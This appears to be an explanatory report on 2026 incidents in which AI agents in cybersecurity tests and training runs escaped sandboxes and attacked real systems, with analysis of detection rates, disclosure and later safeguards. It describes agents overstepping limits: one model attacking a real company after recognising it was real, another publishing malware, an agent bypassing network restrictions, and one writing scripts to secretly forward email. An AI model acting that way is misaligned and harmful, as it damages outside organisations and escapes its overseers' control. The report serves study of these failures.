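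Nobody in Australia had noticed the breach. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that it might never have come to light without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said OpenAI had delayed disclosure because it wanted to understand the facts first. The company now promises to tell affected organisations immediately, The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports. The Australian government is investigating why its own systems missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

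By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. The review covered billions of runs. If there were two billion runs and ten affected each of 100 organisations, that would be one run in two million. A test of 100,000 runs would have about a 5% chance of including such a run. Failures this rare can still affect many organisations when agents run billions of times, but they are almost impossible to predict from tests of ordinary size.

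### Anthropic's three organisations

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April.

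Anthropic expected the agents to attack fictional companies in a simulation with no internet access, and told them so in its instructions. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment.

The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and accessed several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs it eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but it continued. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, worked out that the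 company was real and stopped.

Here the agents mostly mistook the real world for a test and behaved worse as a result. Testers usually worry about the opposite mistake, in which an agent recognises a test and behaves better than it would in use. Training a model to be less suspicious that it is being tested would not remove this danger. It would be better for agents to avoid actions that would do harm if the situation were real, though a cybersecurity test can't measure much if the agent refuses to attack anything.

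Anthropic says its newest model responded best, but warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That description fits the network connection, which people left open, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well, because the model carried on after recognising that a system was real.

The rarity of the six transcripts helps to explain why nobody noticed them for so long. If Anthropic's staff had read 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts at random, they would have had only a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six. For a 95% chance, they would have needed to read about 55,000.

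A shared supplier can also spread a fault between companies. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of another test that Irregular ran, in which a wrongly connected environment again let a model attack a real website with the same name as a fictional target.

| Incident | Who noticed first | From break-in to the developer's discovery | From discovery to telling the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day |
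| Medicare portal | OpenAI, in a later review | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| Three organisations | Anthropic, in a later review | At least 12 weeks for the earliest | 3 days, for the two it could reach |

Lin and colleagues wanted armies to test robots in places without people before fielding them. OpenAI and Anthropic believed they were doing something similar in their cybersecurity tests. But fielding a system means using it where its actions can affect people outside the test team, so in practice the companies had fielded these agents without deciding to, and with fewer safeguards than they would have required for a product.

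### Pauses, a shelved model and safety cases for training

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It later paused some training and tightened its security, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for models it meant to release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It isolated its sandboxes more strictly and now requires automatic monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such a rule might have changed the decision of 27 June, when the staff on call knew the alert was genuine but thought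 the test could continue.

These measures didn't prevent another escape. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. A week later Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In that case the tests revealed a fault before customers encountered it.

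In September OpenAI also proposed requiring developers to have a safety case before a training run may continue. Developers usually write this argument before release, which would have been too late for all three incidents. But OpenAI had tested its sandbox and believed it worked, so a safety case written in June would probably have relied on the isolation that failed in July. The requirement would be more useful if developers also had to show what would happen after an escape, including who would receive the alert and how quickly they could stop the run.

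Outside scrutiny has also grown, partly because OpenAI hadn't disclosed everything. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that in early September researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had made roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. On 16 September the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets rules for reporting unwanted behaviour by its models and includes six reports. The research organisation METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from several developers and wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

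In November OpenAI agreed to give METR and three other outside groups deep access to its models and records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company the same week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. These counts can't be compared as rates because they use different definitions and nobody has published the number of runs behind them.

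### How useful the warnings were

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and there is a good case for that description. None of the accounts of these three incidents reports an injury or death. The known data losses were limited, and most of the models involved had not been released to the public. The discovery of one failure also led two companies to search for others they had missed, which is how supporters of iterative deployment expect early errors to help.

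The attack on Hugging Face was the last of the three incidents but the first that anyone noticed. If Anthropic had found its April cases in April, OpenAI could have checked its own tests before July. The attack also prompted searches because it was unusually conspicuous, with hundreds of agents targeting a company that was able to detect them. The Medicare break-in didn't prompt a search, and an agent that copied a few files from a neglected server might not have either.

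The harm stayed limited partly because the agents were mostly trying to pass a test. By 19 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and agents with a more harmful aim could have used it to do much more damage. The incidents are therefore reassuring about errors that people can still correct weeks later, but they offer little reassurance about a first error that people cannot correct.

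A later case is more encouraging, because OpenAI disclosed it within weeks and it did no harm. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI is unsure of the cause, but suspects training meant to make its models resist malicious instructions hidden in material they read, in which case fixing one fault may have introduced another.
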